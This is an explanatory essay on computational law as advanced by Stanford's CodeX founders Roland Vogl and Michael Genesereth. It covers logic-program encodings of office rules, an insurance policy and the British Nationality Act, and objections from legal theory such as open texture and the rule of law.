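# Roland Vogl and Michael Genesereth on computational law and machine-readable legal rules

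## The Stanford programme: who is behind it, what they teach and what they promise

Computational law combines law and computer science. Its practitioners write legal rules in formal languages so that a computer can apply them to facts and determine, for example, whether a building plan breaks the height limit or a tenant may end a lease. The field is part of legal informatics, the wider study of how people manage legal information, which also includes search engines for case law and software for running a law office. Two of the most persistent advocates of computational law, the lawyer Roland Vogl and the computer scientist Michael Genesereth, work at Stanford University, where they helped to found CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics. They believe that many statutes, regulations and contracts are explicit enough for a machine to apply, and that ordinary people would benefit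 greatly if machines did so.

### CodeX and its founders

Vogl studied law at Innsbruck in Austria and came to Stanford for a master's degree. He then joined Fenwick & West, a Silicon Valley law firm. In June 2025 he recalled on *Pioneers and Pathfinders*, a podcast from the law firm Seyfarth, that Fenwick had let its entire first-year class of lawyers go after the dot-com crash. Stanford hired him as a teaching fellow for a new master's programme in law, science and technology. There he met Genesereth, a specialist in computational logic, the study of how machines derive conclusions from facts and rules. They held a workshop on applying technology to legal questions with Josh Walker, who had built legal databases on the genocide in Rwanda, and CodeX grew out of that workshop.

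The centre's founding year is uncertain, but about 2005 is better supported than 2008. Stanford Law School's *FutureLaw Conference Celebrates CodeX’s 20 Years of Legal-Tech Leadership* puts the start twenty years before April 2025, and Vogl remembers hiring the centre's first fellow, the legal scholar Harry Surden, in about 2005. Victor Li gave the year as 2008 in his 2017 profile of Vogl for the *ABA Journal*.

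Both men have also started companies. A biographical note to Genesereth's *Computational Law*, a talk he gave to journalists in about 2015, lists him among the founders of Teknowledge, CommerceNet and Mergent Systems. Vogl's first big project at CodeX was a "copyright clearance engine", intended to make licensing a snippet of music or video so easy that people would stop pirating it. It became the company SIPX, which ProQuest bought in 2015. According to his official Stanford Law School biography, *Roland Vogl*, he is now a venture partner at Antiportfolio Ventures and advises several legal AI companies, including Midpage.ai and Lawgood. CodeX takes no equity in start-ups, and Vogl calls it an incubator of ideas. But both men are insiders in the legal technology business, so their forecasts about it need evidence from other sources.

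### Answers, not documents

Genesereth (2021) summed up the core of the idea in *The Legacy of Hammurabi* as "Answers, not documents!" Databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis find the statutes and judgments that bear on a question, but someone, usually with training, must then read them and work out what they mean for the case at hand. TurboTax, which millions of Americans use to prepare their tax returns, spares its users that step. They enter their figures, and the program calculates the tax, fills in the forms and, on request, cites the relevant parts of the tax code. CodeX's explainer *What is Computational Law?*, which Genesereth wrote the same year, distinguishes computational law systems by their ability to apply rules to real or hypothetical cases without further input from a human legal expert.

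A system can pass this test however it is built. An ordinary computer program can qualify, though Genesereth prefers logic programs, which are sets of facts and if-then rules from which a general-purpose interpreter derives answers. The rules can also come from outside government. He includes insurance policies, delivery schedules, corporate travel rules and the worksheet Stanford students use to choose their courses, which shows a degree requirement in red until the student meets it and then in blue.

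Such systems can do three jobs. Compliance checking compares the facts with a rule and reports any violation. Legal planning searches for an arrangement of the facts that would satisfy the rule. Regulatory analysis examines the rules themselves, for instance to find rules that nobody could obey all at once. Compliance checking gets most of the attention, and Genesereth regards it as the most immediate use.

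TurboTax is perhaps too convenient an example, because much of tax law is arithmetic and the taxpayer makes the awkward judgements, such as whether a trip was really for business, before the calculation starts. Genesereth himself calls TurboTax "rudimentary". The main dispute about his programme is how far the model applies to rules with less arithmetic and vaguer words.

### Rules as code

Governments have meanwhile taken up a related idea called "rules as code". Mohun and Roberts (2020) describe it in *Cracking the Code*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). As part of the rulemaking process, the government writes an official, machine-consumable version of a rule and issues it alongside the text that people read. Mohun and Roberts aim for "a fundamental transformation of the rulemaking process itself", as quoted in a research study by COHUBICOL,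 a project on computational law.

Both ideas depend on an encoding, a version of a legal rule in a formal language. They differ in who writes it and what legal standing it has. Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, encodes the tax code on its own initiative, and its version is not legally binding. If Intuit encodes a provision incorrectly, the taxpayer still owes what the statute requires. Under rules as code, the state produces the encoding and is the source of any mistakes in it. Rules as code is also narrower, since it leaves out private contracts and company policies. It can end with the publication of the encoding, in which case someone still has to build the application that asks a citizen for the facts and computes the result.

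People do not always distinguish "rules as code" from computational law. Digital Government Hub's *Digitizing Policy + Rules as Code*, an American collection of resources, uses "rules as code" for any translation of rules, laws and policies into machine-consumable form, which comes close to computational law. Some of the work around CodeX fits both terms. Vogl told Seyfarth that colleagues there are looking for ways legislators could publish laws that computers can use more easily.

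### Vogl on lawyers and language models

Vogl's account of the field has changed with the technology. In 2017 he described computational law to Li as "the TurboTax approach to the law", and pointed to self-executing contracts on blockchains and to chatbots that guide people through immigration or traffic law. He also acknowledged a gap between Silicon Valley and everyone else. Law firms, he said, were changing incrementally at best, and the talk of disruption did not match what was happening in them.

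In the spring of 2019, in Vogl and Ashe's *Talking Tech with CodeX*, Vogl divided legal AI into rules-driven and data-driven systems. Rules-driven systems, such as tax software, work from an encoding of the law. Data-driven systems look for statistical patterns, for instance by going through all of a judge's past decisions to predict the next one. Chau and Livermore (2024), in *Computational Legal Studies Comes of Age*, divide the wider field in much the same way, into "law-as-code" and "law-as-data". Vogl counted both kinds of system as computational law at the time, a broader usage than Genesereth's. A program that predicts a judge's vote does not apply rules, and Genesereth's argument does not cover it.

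In the same interview, Vogl predicted that technology would take over tasks but not replace the profession. He said that processing data was already easy to automate, but managing the people involved in a matter was very hard to automate. He considered the "robolawyer" who could match an experienced human mostly hype. He noted that opinions on when a computer might pass the bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers, ranged from a few months of focused effort to never. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed it in 2023, so those who had said never were wrong, though Vogl had distinguished passing the exam from replacing a lawyer.

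He told Seyfarth in June 2025 that ChatGPT had surprised him. Because language models sometimes make things up, he saw "new importance" in the older, narrow, rules-driven kind of computational law, which is deterministic, meaning that the same facts and rules always produce the same answer. (The published transcript is machine-made, so his exact wording is uncertain.) He gave as another reason that lawyers carry the responsibility for a conclusion and must be able to explain it and cite the grounds for it, but nobody can fully trace how a deep-learning system arrived at its output. A CodeX group now studies how explicit rules and knowledge graphs (structured stores of facts) might guide language models.

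This changes what is distinctive about the programme. In 2021 Genesereth could contrast systems that give answers with systems that give documents. Chatbots now give answers too, to anyone and on any area of law, without any encoding of the rules. A rule-based system still differs in that its user can inspect the steps and, if the encoding is faithful, rely on the result. Language models have improved a good deal since June 2025, so Vogl's complaint about invented answers weakens with each generation, while his point about traceable reasons holds up better.

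His public remarks in 2026 have been more general. Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s FutureLaw Explores What Comes Next as AI Reshapes the Law* (2026), an account of CodeX's annual conference in April, quotes him on the "enormous AI-driven transformation of the law" and the need for responsible systems that meet real needs. He did not return there to the merits of rules-driven software, but a conference panel did. The panel's announcement, Stanford Law School's *Computational Law as a Blueprint for AI Reasoning* (2026), argued that high scores on standard evaluations do not prove that an AI model reasons, and that computational law has already shown that deduction from encoded rules works "at scale". It also conceded that legal reasoning includes interpreting statutes, applying precedents and drawing analogies, all of which involve more than executing rules.

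### The Stanford course

Vogl and Genesereth have taught their subject together since at least 2014. That spring they recorded their course, Legal Informatics, and released the lectures free online as eight videos, each an hour and a half to two hours long. *Summer School Anyone?*, a notice on the Canadian legal website Slaw, gives the syllabus. The first module covered legal document management, which included electronic research, specialised databases and e-discovery, the search of digital files for evidence in a lawsuit. The second covered what the teachers called legal infrastructure, or how firms find clients and organise their work, with a week on access to justice. Computational law came last, in a module on expert systems, computable contracts (contracts precise enough for a machine to determine whether given facts comply with them) and the unauthorised practice of law. The last topic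 is relevant because American states reserve legal advice to licensed lawyers, and software that tells people what the law requires of them comes close to unauthorised practice.

The course eventually took the name of its third module. CodeX's *Courses* lists LAW 4019 as Legal Informatics until spring 2019 and as Computational Law in spring 2021. The latest listed run, in spring 2025, added a third teacher, Megan Ma, an associate director of CodeX.

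Stanford Law School's catalogue lists *Computational Law* as a one-unit course with at most 20 places, offered jointly with the computer science department as CS 204. Students read about the theory of encoding regulations, review the technology and its applications, discuss the philosophical and legal implications, and do practical exercises. As of August 2026, the law school listed no offering after spring 2025. CodeX's student teaching in 2026 had a different emphasis. In April it ran a bootcamp where teams of law, engineering, computer science and business students built prototypes of AI agents for legal work, followed by a hackathon on language models and law with more than 600 participants.

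### What they promise

The programme starts from a complaint about the volume and complexity of law. Genesereth tells of a flood at his house, when page 32 of his insurance contract covered water damage but page 112 excluded damage from flood water. He likes to add that American regulations on the sale of cabbage run to 26,911 words, a much-repeated legend that matches no known regulation, though in 2021 he qualified the claim with "reputedly". The complaint does not depend on that example, because people who cannot find or understand a rule cannot plan around it. Genesereth treats this as an information problem that software can reduce.

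Genesereth's best-known image for the remedy is the "cop in the backseat", a friendly police officer who rides along in an unfamiliar state and tells the driver the speed limit, where U-turns are legal and when parking is allowed. He would put such advice in car dashboards, phones and online shops, so that people get it when they are deciding what to do. For example, when a walker in Maine photographs a flower, one app could identify it as an orchid and another could warn that picking it is illegal. He argues that this has become practical because so much activity now passes through computers that already hold the necessary facts. But the orchid warning depends on the first app naming the plant correctly, and on someone having encoded the state's rule and kept it current.

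The programme's most concrete promise is easier compliance. Architects submit plans to a city, wait weeks, learn of a violation and start again. One of CodeX's first projects, led by Surden, aimed to build the check into the design software so that architects would see violations as they drew. The project ran out of money before it was finished, so although it illustrates the idea well, it provides no evidence that the idea saves time.

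The programme's most widely appealing promise is better access to justice. In LexBlog's *An Interview With Legal Informatics Pioneer, Roland Vogl* (2019), Vogl spoke of bringing legal tools "to everyone in society, not just legal professionals". Genesereth expects such tools to help people get what governments and insurers owe them. Neither man expects lawyers to disappear. But the people least likely to have a lawyer may also be the last to get the software. Vogl conceded to Seyfarth that firms with money tend to try new technology before legal aid groups do, and said the benefits should then spread "at least in theory". A fair test of this promise would measure whether people without a lawyer get better outcomes, not only whether a program gives correct answers.

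Genesereth also expects enforcement to become less random, and so to cause less resentment among people who are fined while others go free. The friendly officer's advice may lead more drivers to obey the law, but it doesn't affect who gets caught among those who don't. To make enforcement less random, the officer would have to report violations, a possibility Genesereth raises but leaves open.

Genesereth's last and boldest claim is that computers could let society keep the benefits of complex rules without the harm. Detailed rules can fit many different situations, where a simple rule treats everyone alike, but people cannot absorb the detail. If computers read the rules for them, he argues, legislators could write more detailed ones than they now dare. He suggests speed limits that vary with the type of car, or with the driver's age and eyesight. This could worsen the problem it is meant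 to solve, because a driver whose limit depends on a dozen conditions would need a computer just to know the law, and would have little means of noticing when the computer was wrong.

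## How a legal rule or contract becomes a logic program

If a computer makes a mistake about a speed limit, how easily people can catch it depends partly on how the rule was written for the computer. Nathaniel Love and Genesereth's 2005 conference paper, also called *Computational Law*, set out the approach that CodeX still favours. They proposed writing laws, contract terms and business rules that refer directly to the records of online transactions, so that a program could reason from the rules and the records together.

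Genesereth usually demonstrates with a much smaller example, an office policy that forbids managers from sharing an office with a direct subordinate. He maintains that government regulations work the same way.

### An office rule, step by step

In the version that Genesereth published in 2015, John manages Ken and Kat, while Jill manages Mary and Mike. The program needs these facts and a record of who sits where:

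```
manages(john, ken)      manages(john, kat)
manages(jill, mary)     manages(jill, mike)
office(john, 22)        office(ken, 22)
office(jill, 24)        office(kat, 24)
```

It also needs a definition of "officemate" and the policy itself. Capital letters are variables, which can stand for any person or room:

```
officemate(X, Y)  if  office(X, Z) and office(Y, Z) and X ≠ Y
illegal(X, Y)     if  manages(X, Y) and officemate(X, Y)
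```

A manually entered list of officemates would be wrong as soon as someone moved and nobody updated it. Stanford University's online course on logic programming recommends rules over stored facts partly for this reason.

The interpreter works by matching facts to conditions. John is in office 22, Ken is in office 22, and they are different people, so John is an officemate of Ken. John also manages Ken, so the arrangement is illegal. The record of these steps is a derivation tree, with the conclusion at the top and its support underneath:

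```
illegal(john, ken)
├─ manages(john, ken)          fact
└─ officemate(john, ken)       from the definition
   ├─ office(john, 22)         fact
   ├─ office(ken, 22)          fact
   └─ john ≠ ken
```

The interpreter can work without a definition of "office", but it needs complete facts to find every violation. The list has no office for Mike, although Genesereth's prose description of the same company puts him in room 24 with Jill, his manager. Their sharing a room is a second violation, which the program doesn't detect because nobody entered Mike's room.

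### Planning and conflicting rules

The same two rules can also help someone assign the offices. The interpreter searches for room assignments in which nothing is illegal. Genesereth printed a supposed solution in 2015, but it repeats his starting arrangement, with John and Ken still together in room 22.

A correct plan is easy to work out by hand. Suppose John stays in 22 and Jill in 24. Each of the four subordinates could go in either room, which gives 16 possible placements. Ken and Kat cannot join John, so they must go in 24, and Mary and Mike cannot join Jill, so they must go in 22. This is the only placement that complies with the rules. Running the printed plan through the rules would have exposed its error immediately.

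Planning takes more computation than checking. Twenty subordinates and two rooms would allow more than a million placements. A good planner rules out many of them at once, as when barring Ken from room 22 removes half.

Genesereth's example of conflicting rules adds a "skunkworks", a team that develops new products apart from the rest of a company. Every project must have a manager and subordinates, no manager may share an office with a subordinate, and all skunkworks staff must work in one common room. The manager and subordinates of any skunkworks project must therefore share the common room, which breaks the rule against sharing an office. This conflict remains however the company hires or moves its staff. The argument relies on two premises that Genesereth leaves unstated, that the manager counts as skunkworks staff and that the common room counts as an office. A lawyer defending the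 common room would probably challenge these premises first. The program can find the conflict, but a person must decide which rule takes precedence.

Real contracts contain less obvious problems. Genesereth borrows a clause from a Michigan university's student lease that Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, had used to show how conditions accumulate. The university may end the lease on 30 days' written notice if, among other things, the student leaves the university. But 24 hours' notice is enough in several listed cases, including when the student is no longer enrolled. A student who drops out fits both descriptions. If the 24-hour exception prevails, as its wording suggests, the 30-day rule for students who leave almost never applies. A reader can easily miss this in a long sentence, but anyone encoding the clause has to decide how to handle it.

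### Logic or ordinary code

Genesereth could have written the office policy in Java or C. Programs in these languages are mostly imperative, meaning they list the steps the computer should carry out. A logic program is declarative, so its author describes the situation and the goal, and the interpreter works out the steps. The opening chapter of Stanford's *Logic Programming* course illustrates the difference with family relations. From one definition of a grandparent as the parent of a parent, an interpreter can test whether Ann is Bob's grandparent, list Bob's grandparents or Ann's grandchildren, or compile a table of all such pairs. A traditional programmer would write a different program for each task.

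Goodenough and Genesereth, in *Why a Logic Programming Approach Works for Automating Insurance Contracts*, use an insurance policy to compare imperative and logic programs. To establish whether the policy is in effect, an imperative program might check first that the customer has signed, then that the insurer has signed, then that the customer has paid the premium. If customers can sign either on paper or electronically, the programmer needs a branch for each method and must connect each branch to the next check. In a logic program, the programmer adds one rule for the extra method. CodeX's *Computable Contracts and Insurance* (2021) adds that contract clauses already resemble if-then rules, and that a programmer need not put the rules of a logic program in a fixed order.

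The best argument for using logic in legal work is probably that a logic program can explain its results. Genesereth illustrates this with Portico, a prototype from Symbium that helps architects and homeowners comply with planning and building codes. When Portico rejects a plan, it can cite the building's actual shadow line and the allowable one, and users can see how the program arrived at each. The explanation comes from the derivation tree, so it doesn't require a separate program. But the tree only shows how the encoded rules led to the result, so the explanation would look just as orderly if someone had encoded the shadow rule wrongly.

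Genesereth concedes that ordinary programs have substantial advantages. They usually run efficiently, many more people can write them, and companies have long experience managing such projects. Goodenough and Genesereth accept that imperative code works well for a single, well-defined task such as analysing a claim, and that programmers can express most contracts in several kinds of programming language. The choice is therefore largely a matter of cost and convenience. An insurer that only wants to process claims faster could reasonably stay with Java. Logic programming becomes more attractive as people want to use the same rules to answer more kinds of question.

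The CodeX group often uses Epilog, a close relative of Prolog, the best-known logic programming language. According to Stanford University's *Epilog*, the language differs from Prolog mainly in separating facts from rules and in having its own way of defining changes to the facts. Its rules look much like the ones above, except that ":-" means "if" and "&" means "and". Other logic languages can express more, but according to the Stanford course, Epilog's limits are acceptable because its programs are "computationally better behaved" and easier to understand.

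Few lawyers want to write in any of these languages, and plain English is too ambiguous to replace them. Genesereth's example is "There is a girl in the room with a telescope", where the telescope could belong to the girl or the room. As a compromise, he suggests Logical English, Kowalski's restricted form of English, in which sentences read almost naturally but have only one logical meaning.

### A small insurance policy

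Insurance suits this approach well because, as CodeX puts it, the contract is the product. The insurer sells a promise to pay if certain things happen. Goodenough and Genesereth break that promise into five questions. Is the policy in force? Has the customer met its conditions? Has something happened that triggers a payment? Does an exclusion apply? How much does the insurer owe? The policy below is fictional, including its dates and amounts. *C* is a claim.

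```
covered(C)         if  in_force(C) and conditions_met(C)
                       and triggered(C) and not excluded(C)
in_force(C)        if  loss_date(C, D) and D is in 2026
                       and premium_paid(2026)
conditions_met(C)  if  days_empty(C, N) and N ≤ 30
triggered(C)       if  damage(C, water)
excluded(C)        if  source(C, flood)
benefit(C, B)      if  covered(C) and loss(C, L) and L > 500
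                       and B = the smaller of L − 500 and 20,000
```

The policy covers water damage during 2026 if the customer has paid the premium and has not left the house empty for more than 30 days. It excludes flood water. The insurer pays the loss minus a $500 deductible, up to $20,000.

Suppose a customer reports $8,000 of water damage on 10 March 2026. She had paid her premium and left the house empty for three days. She leaves the box for the water's source blank. The interpreter cannot derive that the claim is excluded, so it treats "not excluded" as true and returns "covered" and a benefit of $7,500. If the water came from a river that burst its banks, the correct benefit is zero. Once an adjuster enters the source as flood, the exclusion applies and the program no longer returns "covered" or the $7,500 benefit.

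Under this convention, called negation as failure, a statement counts as false when the interpreter cannot derive it from the facts and rules supplied. This works well when records are complete. If a railway timetable shows no train at noon, a traveller can safely conclude that there isn't one. The convention is unreliable when a fact may be missing only because nobody asked about it. A missing fact can produce a wrong "covered" if the rule contains a "not". Otherwise it can produce a wrong "not covered", as it would have if the record of the customer's premium had gone missing.

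The insurer could require an answer about the source before the program runs. It could also rewrite the trigger so that a claim succeeds only if the source is known and is not flood, but then a claim that left the source blank would be refused. The safest design adds a third result, "not enough information", for claims where a relevant answer is missing.

A missing rule can produce a wrong result just as a missing fact can. If the encoder had overlooked the flood exclusion, every flood claim would have succeeded, however carefully customers filled in the form. That would be an easy mistake to make with Genesereth's own policy, where the exclusion appears some eighty pages after the coverage. *What You'll Be Building*, CodeX's instructions for participants in a hackathon, deals with this risk at length. Participants encode one benefit of a policy at a time, and only whether it covers a claim,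 not how much it pays. They must then submit evidence that the encoding is correct, but not proof, because nobody can prove mathematically that a formal rule matches an informal text. CodeX suggests citing the wording behind each part, testing claims that should succeed and claims that should fail, and showing that no exclusion has been missed. It also advises participants to record their judgement calls, such as whether a list of examples in a definition is exhaustive.

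CodeX's 2021 paper distinguishes a minimal computable contract, in which code for the most important obligations sits beside the ordinary wording, from a maximal one, in which every clause is code and there may be no wording. Someone can compare the code with the wording when a contract has both, but a customer whose contract is only code would have nothing to check it against.

A faithful encoding of the policy can also be used to compare it with other policies. Suppose a rival insurer sells the same policy without the flood exclusion. A program could search for a claim that only one of the policies covers, and would return water damage from a flood. That would help a customer choose between them, provided that both encodings were complete.

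### The British Nationality Act

A real statute is a better test than an invented policy, which can be as tidy as its author likes. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) reports that a team at Imperial College London encoded most of the law that defines British citizenship. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. The result had about 500 rules.

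Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if either parent is, at the time of the birth, a British citizen or settled in the country. In the notation used above:

```
citizen(X)       if  born_in(X, uk) and born_on(X, D)
                     and D is on or after 1 January 1983
                     and parent(P, X) and qualifies(P, D)
qualifies(P, D)  if  citizen_on(P, D)
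qualifies(P, D)  if  settled_on(P, D)
```

The two rules for "qualifies" express the "or" in the section. In the published demonstration, the team asked whether Peter, born in Britain on 3 May 1983, was a citizen in January 1984. The program worked backwards from that question to the status of his father, William, and then to William's birth and right of abode under an older immigration law. It concluded that Peter was a citizen. The user could type "why" to see which rule required a piece of information, and "how" to see the grounds for the answer.

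Sergot and colleagues had to revise their first version of section 1(1). Section 1(3) applies only to people who are not already citizens under the earlier subsections, so the program had to record the section under which each person acquired citizenship, and the date. They then found that section 47 let children become legitimate when their parents later married. Since only a legitimate child had a father for the purposes of the Act, whether someone was a child's parent depended on the date, and they had to revise their rules for parenthood. Once the program had hundreds of rules, they found that the difficulty of a change was "largely a matter of luck".

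The order of the rules affected the quality of the Imperial program's dialogue with the user, although CodeX says that order need not matter. Prolog also sometimes went into an infinite loop. The Stanford course describes logic programs as typically easier to modify than traditional ones, but Sergot and colleagues acknowledged that, for a fixed set of questions, decision trees had many of the same advantages as logic, and programmers could write them in ordinary languages such as Cobol. Exceptions need particular care. Gordon argues in *The Role of Exceptions in Models of the Law* that putting every exception into one detailed rule is logically clear but useless in a model of realistic size. The Imperial team sometimes avoided this by giving an exception its own rule, as the policy above does with "excluded".

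The experiment is strong evidence that logic can express a statute, but much weaker evidence of accuracy. The team tried only a limited number of real and imaginary people and never intended to build a working service. By December 1983 the team was running about 150 of the rules on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The Act was also a favourable choice, because it was fairly self-contained and the courts had not yet interpreted it. Where it used vague phrases such as "good character", the program could give a conditional answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

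Genesereth lists three features of the Act that were hard to encode: references to other provisions, defaults such as "unless the contrary is shown", and conditions that depend on what an official believes. He wrote in 2015 that later work had "largely" dealt with them. That is fair if he meant that programmers have found ways to encode such provisions, but some of their methods leave the hard part to a person.

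Sergot and colleagues handled simple cross-references, which gave the least trouble, by attaching the section number to each conclusion. They had a harder time with a provision about people who would have become citizens had they not died. The drafters had used that phrase to avoid spelling out a complicated set of conditions, so the team had to spell them out, which it called "extremely tedious".

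The method had a flaw in how it handled defaults. Section 1(2) concerns newborn babies found abandoned in the United Kingdom. Unless someone shows otherwise, the law presumes that such a baby was born there to a parent who was British or settled. A programmer might write that the baby is a citizen if it is not the case that the parents did not qualify. If both "nots" mean "the program cannot derive it", a program with no information about the parents cannot derive that either of them qualified. It therefore infers that neither did and denies citizenship to the child the section protects.

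The team worked around this by requiring the user to enter the parents' failure to qualify, and by requesting it only after the user had identified both parents. Later languages, such as those for answer set programming, can distinguish "false" from "not derivable". The Stanford course lists answer set programming among the more expressive alternatives to Epilog, so an author who prefers Epilog may still need a workaround.

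Another danger is that a program that lists three ways to become a citizen will exclude any fourth. In *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, Kowalski proposed that programs should use negation as failure only after someone has declared the relevant list complete. Section 37(4) of the Act makes such a declaration for the statuses it covers, ruling out any route to them except those in the Act.

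Rules that depend on an official's judgment are easy to encode, but a program can't easily make that judgment itself. Section 3(4) lets the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, treat a twelve-month limit as six years in special circumstances. The team wrote one rule for the ordinary case and another that applies only if the minister so decides. Section 40 needs more care, because it forbids the minister to deprive people of citizenship unless satisfied that their remaining citizens is not conducive to the public good. As Kowalski pointed out, a literal translation would let the program infer that the minister must have been satisfied because the minister had deprived someone of citizenship, which would turn a limit on the minister's power into a presumption in the minister's favour. He instead made the minister's satisfaction a condition of every rule that permits deprivation. Someone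 still has to tell the program whether the minister is satisfied. The program can therefore help a clerk check that a decision followed the required form, but it has no rule for whether the minister ought to be satisfied, which is what a person about to lose their citizenship wants to know.

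## Objections from legal theory and the replies to them

Ordinary words can cause the same trouble as a minister's opinion, because a program can include the condition "if the object is a vehicle" without being able to tell whether a particular object is a vehicle. Legal theorists worried about such words long before anyone tried to program them. They also have objections that would remain even if programs handled the words perfectly.

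### "No vehicles in the park"

The standard example, which the philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed in 1961, is the rule "No vehicles in the park". A car is plainly a vehicle, but Genesereth asks whether a bicycle, a skateboard, a baby stroller or a horse is one, and whether a helicopter hovering ten feet above the grass is in the park. Lawyers call this kind of vagueness open texture. The word "vehicle" has clear cases, but the rule does not settle the others in advance.

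Genesereth sees good reasons not to define every term. Inventions such as the motorised skateboard are hard to fit into old definitions, and politicians sometimes leave a word vague on purpose because they cannot agree on anything more exact. In 2015 he proposed limiting where the technology is used. Either users decide for themselves whether a vague term applies when they enter the facts, or developers avoid rules that contain many such terms.

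Janeček and Sartor (2026), in *Legal interpretation and AI*, illustrate the problem with leaving legal judgments to the user. John wants to take his racing bike into the park, and he must tell the program whether his "device" is a vehicle. If he answers yes, the program concludes that he may not bring it in. But John presumably consulted the program because he didn't know whether the ban on vehicles covered bikes, so the program only repeats his own guess in the form of a legal conclusion.

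A park official could answer the question with some authority, so this approach can work for software used inside a government office. It fits badly with CodeX's definition of a computational law system as one that needs no further input from a legal expert. If the question calls for expertise, a layperson's answer is unreliable. The program could instead tell John that the answer depends on the word "vehicle" and show him the relevant rulings, but that would again give him documents instead of an answer.

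The encoder can also settle the question beforehand by adding a second rule:

```
prohibited(X)  if  vehicle(X)
vehicle(X)     if  bicycle(X)
```

Now John only has to say whether he has a bicycle, which anyone can do. But as Janeček and Sartor point out, "interpretive power" passes from the person applying the rule to the engineer who wrote the program. They imagine a child, Tom, who has a small bicycle. A park keeper could easily decide that a child's bike doesn't count as a vehicle, but under the engineer's rule it does, unless somebody has written an exception.

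Avoiding vague rules is sensible and leaves plenty to encode, such as parking hours, building heights and filing deadlines. But it weakens computational law's promise of access to justice, because a tenant disputing whether her landlord made "reasonable" repairs needs help with the very word the developers avoided. The legal scholar Laurence Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, fears a two-tier system in which people with money get advice tailored to their case and everyone else gets a program's standard output.

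When Janeček and Sartor put the park question to ChatGPT 5.2, they got the answer that a ban meant to protect pedestrians probably covers bicycles, that one aimed at noise and engines probably doesn't, and that the safest course is to assume even children's bikes are banned. Laypeople such as Tom's parents would learn more from this than from a prompt asking whether Tom's bike is a vehicle. Janeček and Sartor would still trust such suggestions only if a skilled lawyer checked them, partly because models can cite authorities that don't exist. But even a model that never did so could only predict how a court would settle a question the law has left open.

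### Rules, cases and analogies

Genesereth also discusses the computer scientist Edwina Rissland's objection that law is more than "simply applying rules to facts via modus ponens". Modus ponens is the inference from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B", which a logic program makes repeatedly. Lawyers also compare a new dispute with old ones and argue about which differences matter.

Rissland, Ashley and Loui, in *AI and Law* (2003), describe programs that reason from past cases. HYPO used appeal decisions to produce arguments for both sides of a trade-secrets dispute. CABARET combined rules with cases to analyse the American tax deduction for a home office. When a taxpayer met all but one of a rule's conditions, CABARET used earlier cases to argue that the taxpayer had met the last one or that it wasn't necessary. So even in tax law, the source of Genesereth's favourite example, the rules alone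 may not settle a case.

Genesereth places computational law close to legal formalism, which treats written rules as definitive because the people who wrote them have supposedly already weighed all the competing interests. He contrasts it with legal realism, which in his account lets judges balance the parties' interests case by case. Many realists would say that they were describing how judges decide, not giving them permission to balance interests. Genesereth concedes that deduction alone cannot handle a case that requires analogy.

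Genesereth thinks his approach suits civil-law countries, where courts take the written law more or less literally, better than common-law countries, where judges develop the law through their decisions. But he notes that the United States also has many "categorical" statutes that leave judges little discretion, such as building codes, export restrictions and workplace safety rules. How well the approach fits probably depends more on the type of statute than on the type of legal system, since civil codes also contain vague terms such as "good faith", and a two-hour parking limit is equally categorical in California and France.

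Genesereth also argues that once courts have ruled often enough on a vague phrase, their rulings amount to a set of categorical constraints, which a programmer can encode together with the statute. If courts had held that bicycles and e-scooters are vehicles but prams are not, for example, three extra rules would cover them. This is a good answer for settled points, but it doesn't help with new inventions that courts haven't ruled on. Chau and Livermore note that the reading of a vague term may depend on the jurisdiction, the official and the year, so even for settled points an encoder has to choose one reading and keep it current.

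By 2021 Genesereth was comparing legislation to programming and what courts do to debugging. Judges deal with the ambiguities and exceptions that legislators missed, and precedent corrects the law for later cases. The Imperial College team's work on the British Nationality Act supports the comparison in one sense. According to Rissland and colleagues, it showed that a logic program could help drafters find conflicts and ambiguities in a statute before it passed.

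The comparison with debugging fits courts less well. A programmer who fixes a bug usually knows what the program was supposed to do, but a judge who rules on whether a park's vehicle ban covers Tom's bicycle may be deciding what the ban was supposed to do. Genesereth partly acknowledges this when he says that automating the work of judges would require some idea of what people want and a policy on fairness. Courts can also correct only the mistakes that someone brings to them, and a family that an app has turned away from a park is unlikely to sue.

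Genesereth also compares legal software to Newtonian mechanics, which is strictly speaking wrong but which people rely on in "99.99%" of daily life. He argues that legal software can be useful in the same way, with courts to deal with the failures. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfection, because most drivers who want to know a speed limit have an ordinary car and an ordinary question. But physicists know where Newton's laws break down and can calculate the error, whereas a person using a legal app has no warning that her case is an exception. The percentage also describes physics and is not an estimate for law. People may be likelier to look up a rule when their situation is unusual, in which case the software would be used for a disproportionate number of hard cases.

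Other researchers offer a stronger reply by no longer requiring the rules to be consistent. Janeček and Sartor describe argumentation systems, which can hold conflicting arguments and determine which ones prevail. In their example, the park keeper argues that "vehicle" in ordinary language includes bicycles. Tom's side argues that the ban is meant to protect safety and peace in the park, and that a child's bike harms neither. If arguments from purpose outrank arguments from ordinary language, the keeper's argument fails and Tom can ride in. This is much closer to what lawyers do, but someone still has to supply the ranking, and two judges might rank the arguments differently.

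### Who decides what the law means

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt raises an objection about power, which better reasoning would not resolve. Hildebrandt (2023), in *Legal Technologies and the Rule of Law*, concludes that computational law "has no future in constitutional democracies". She uses the term more narrowly than Genesereth does, to mean only systems whose output has legal effect, as when a legislature gives computer code the force of law or a computer's prediction determines the outcome of a court case. Her definition would exclude tax software that only helps someone fill in a return.

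Hildebrandt argues that in a constitutional democracy the legislature enacts a rule but an independent court decides what it means. She thinks the gap between a rule and its execution protects people from arbitrary power, though enthusiasts for automation tend to see it as a defect. Without that gap, a government whose code applied its own rules would be the judge in its own case. She adds that code stays as written while the meaning of ordinary language keeps changing.

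Genesereth could accept much of this, since he also wants courts to handle the cases that software gets wrong. Automation and judicial review can coexist. Diver reports that the Dutch tax authority automatically executes tax rules written in RegelSpraak, a tightly restricted form of Dutch. Hildebrandt's gap remains as long as taxpayers can challenge the result before a court that reads the statute for itself. But she also worries about tools that change the law without having legal force, for example by encouraging legislators to restrict themselves to what code can handle.

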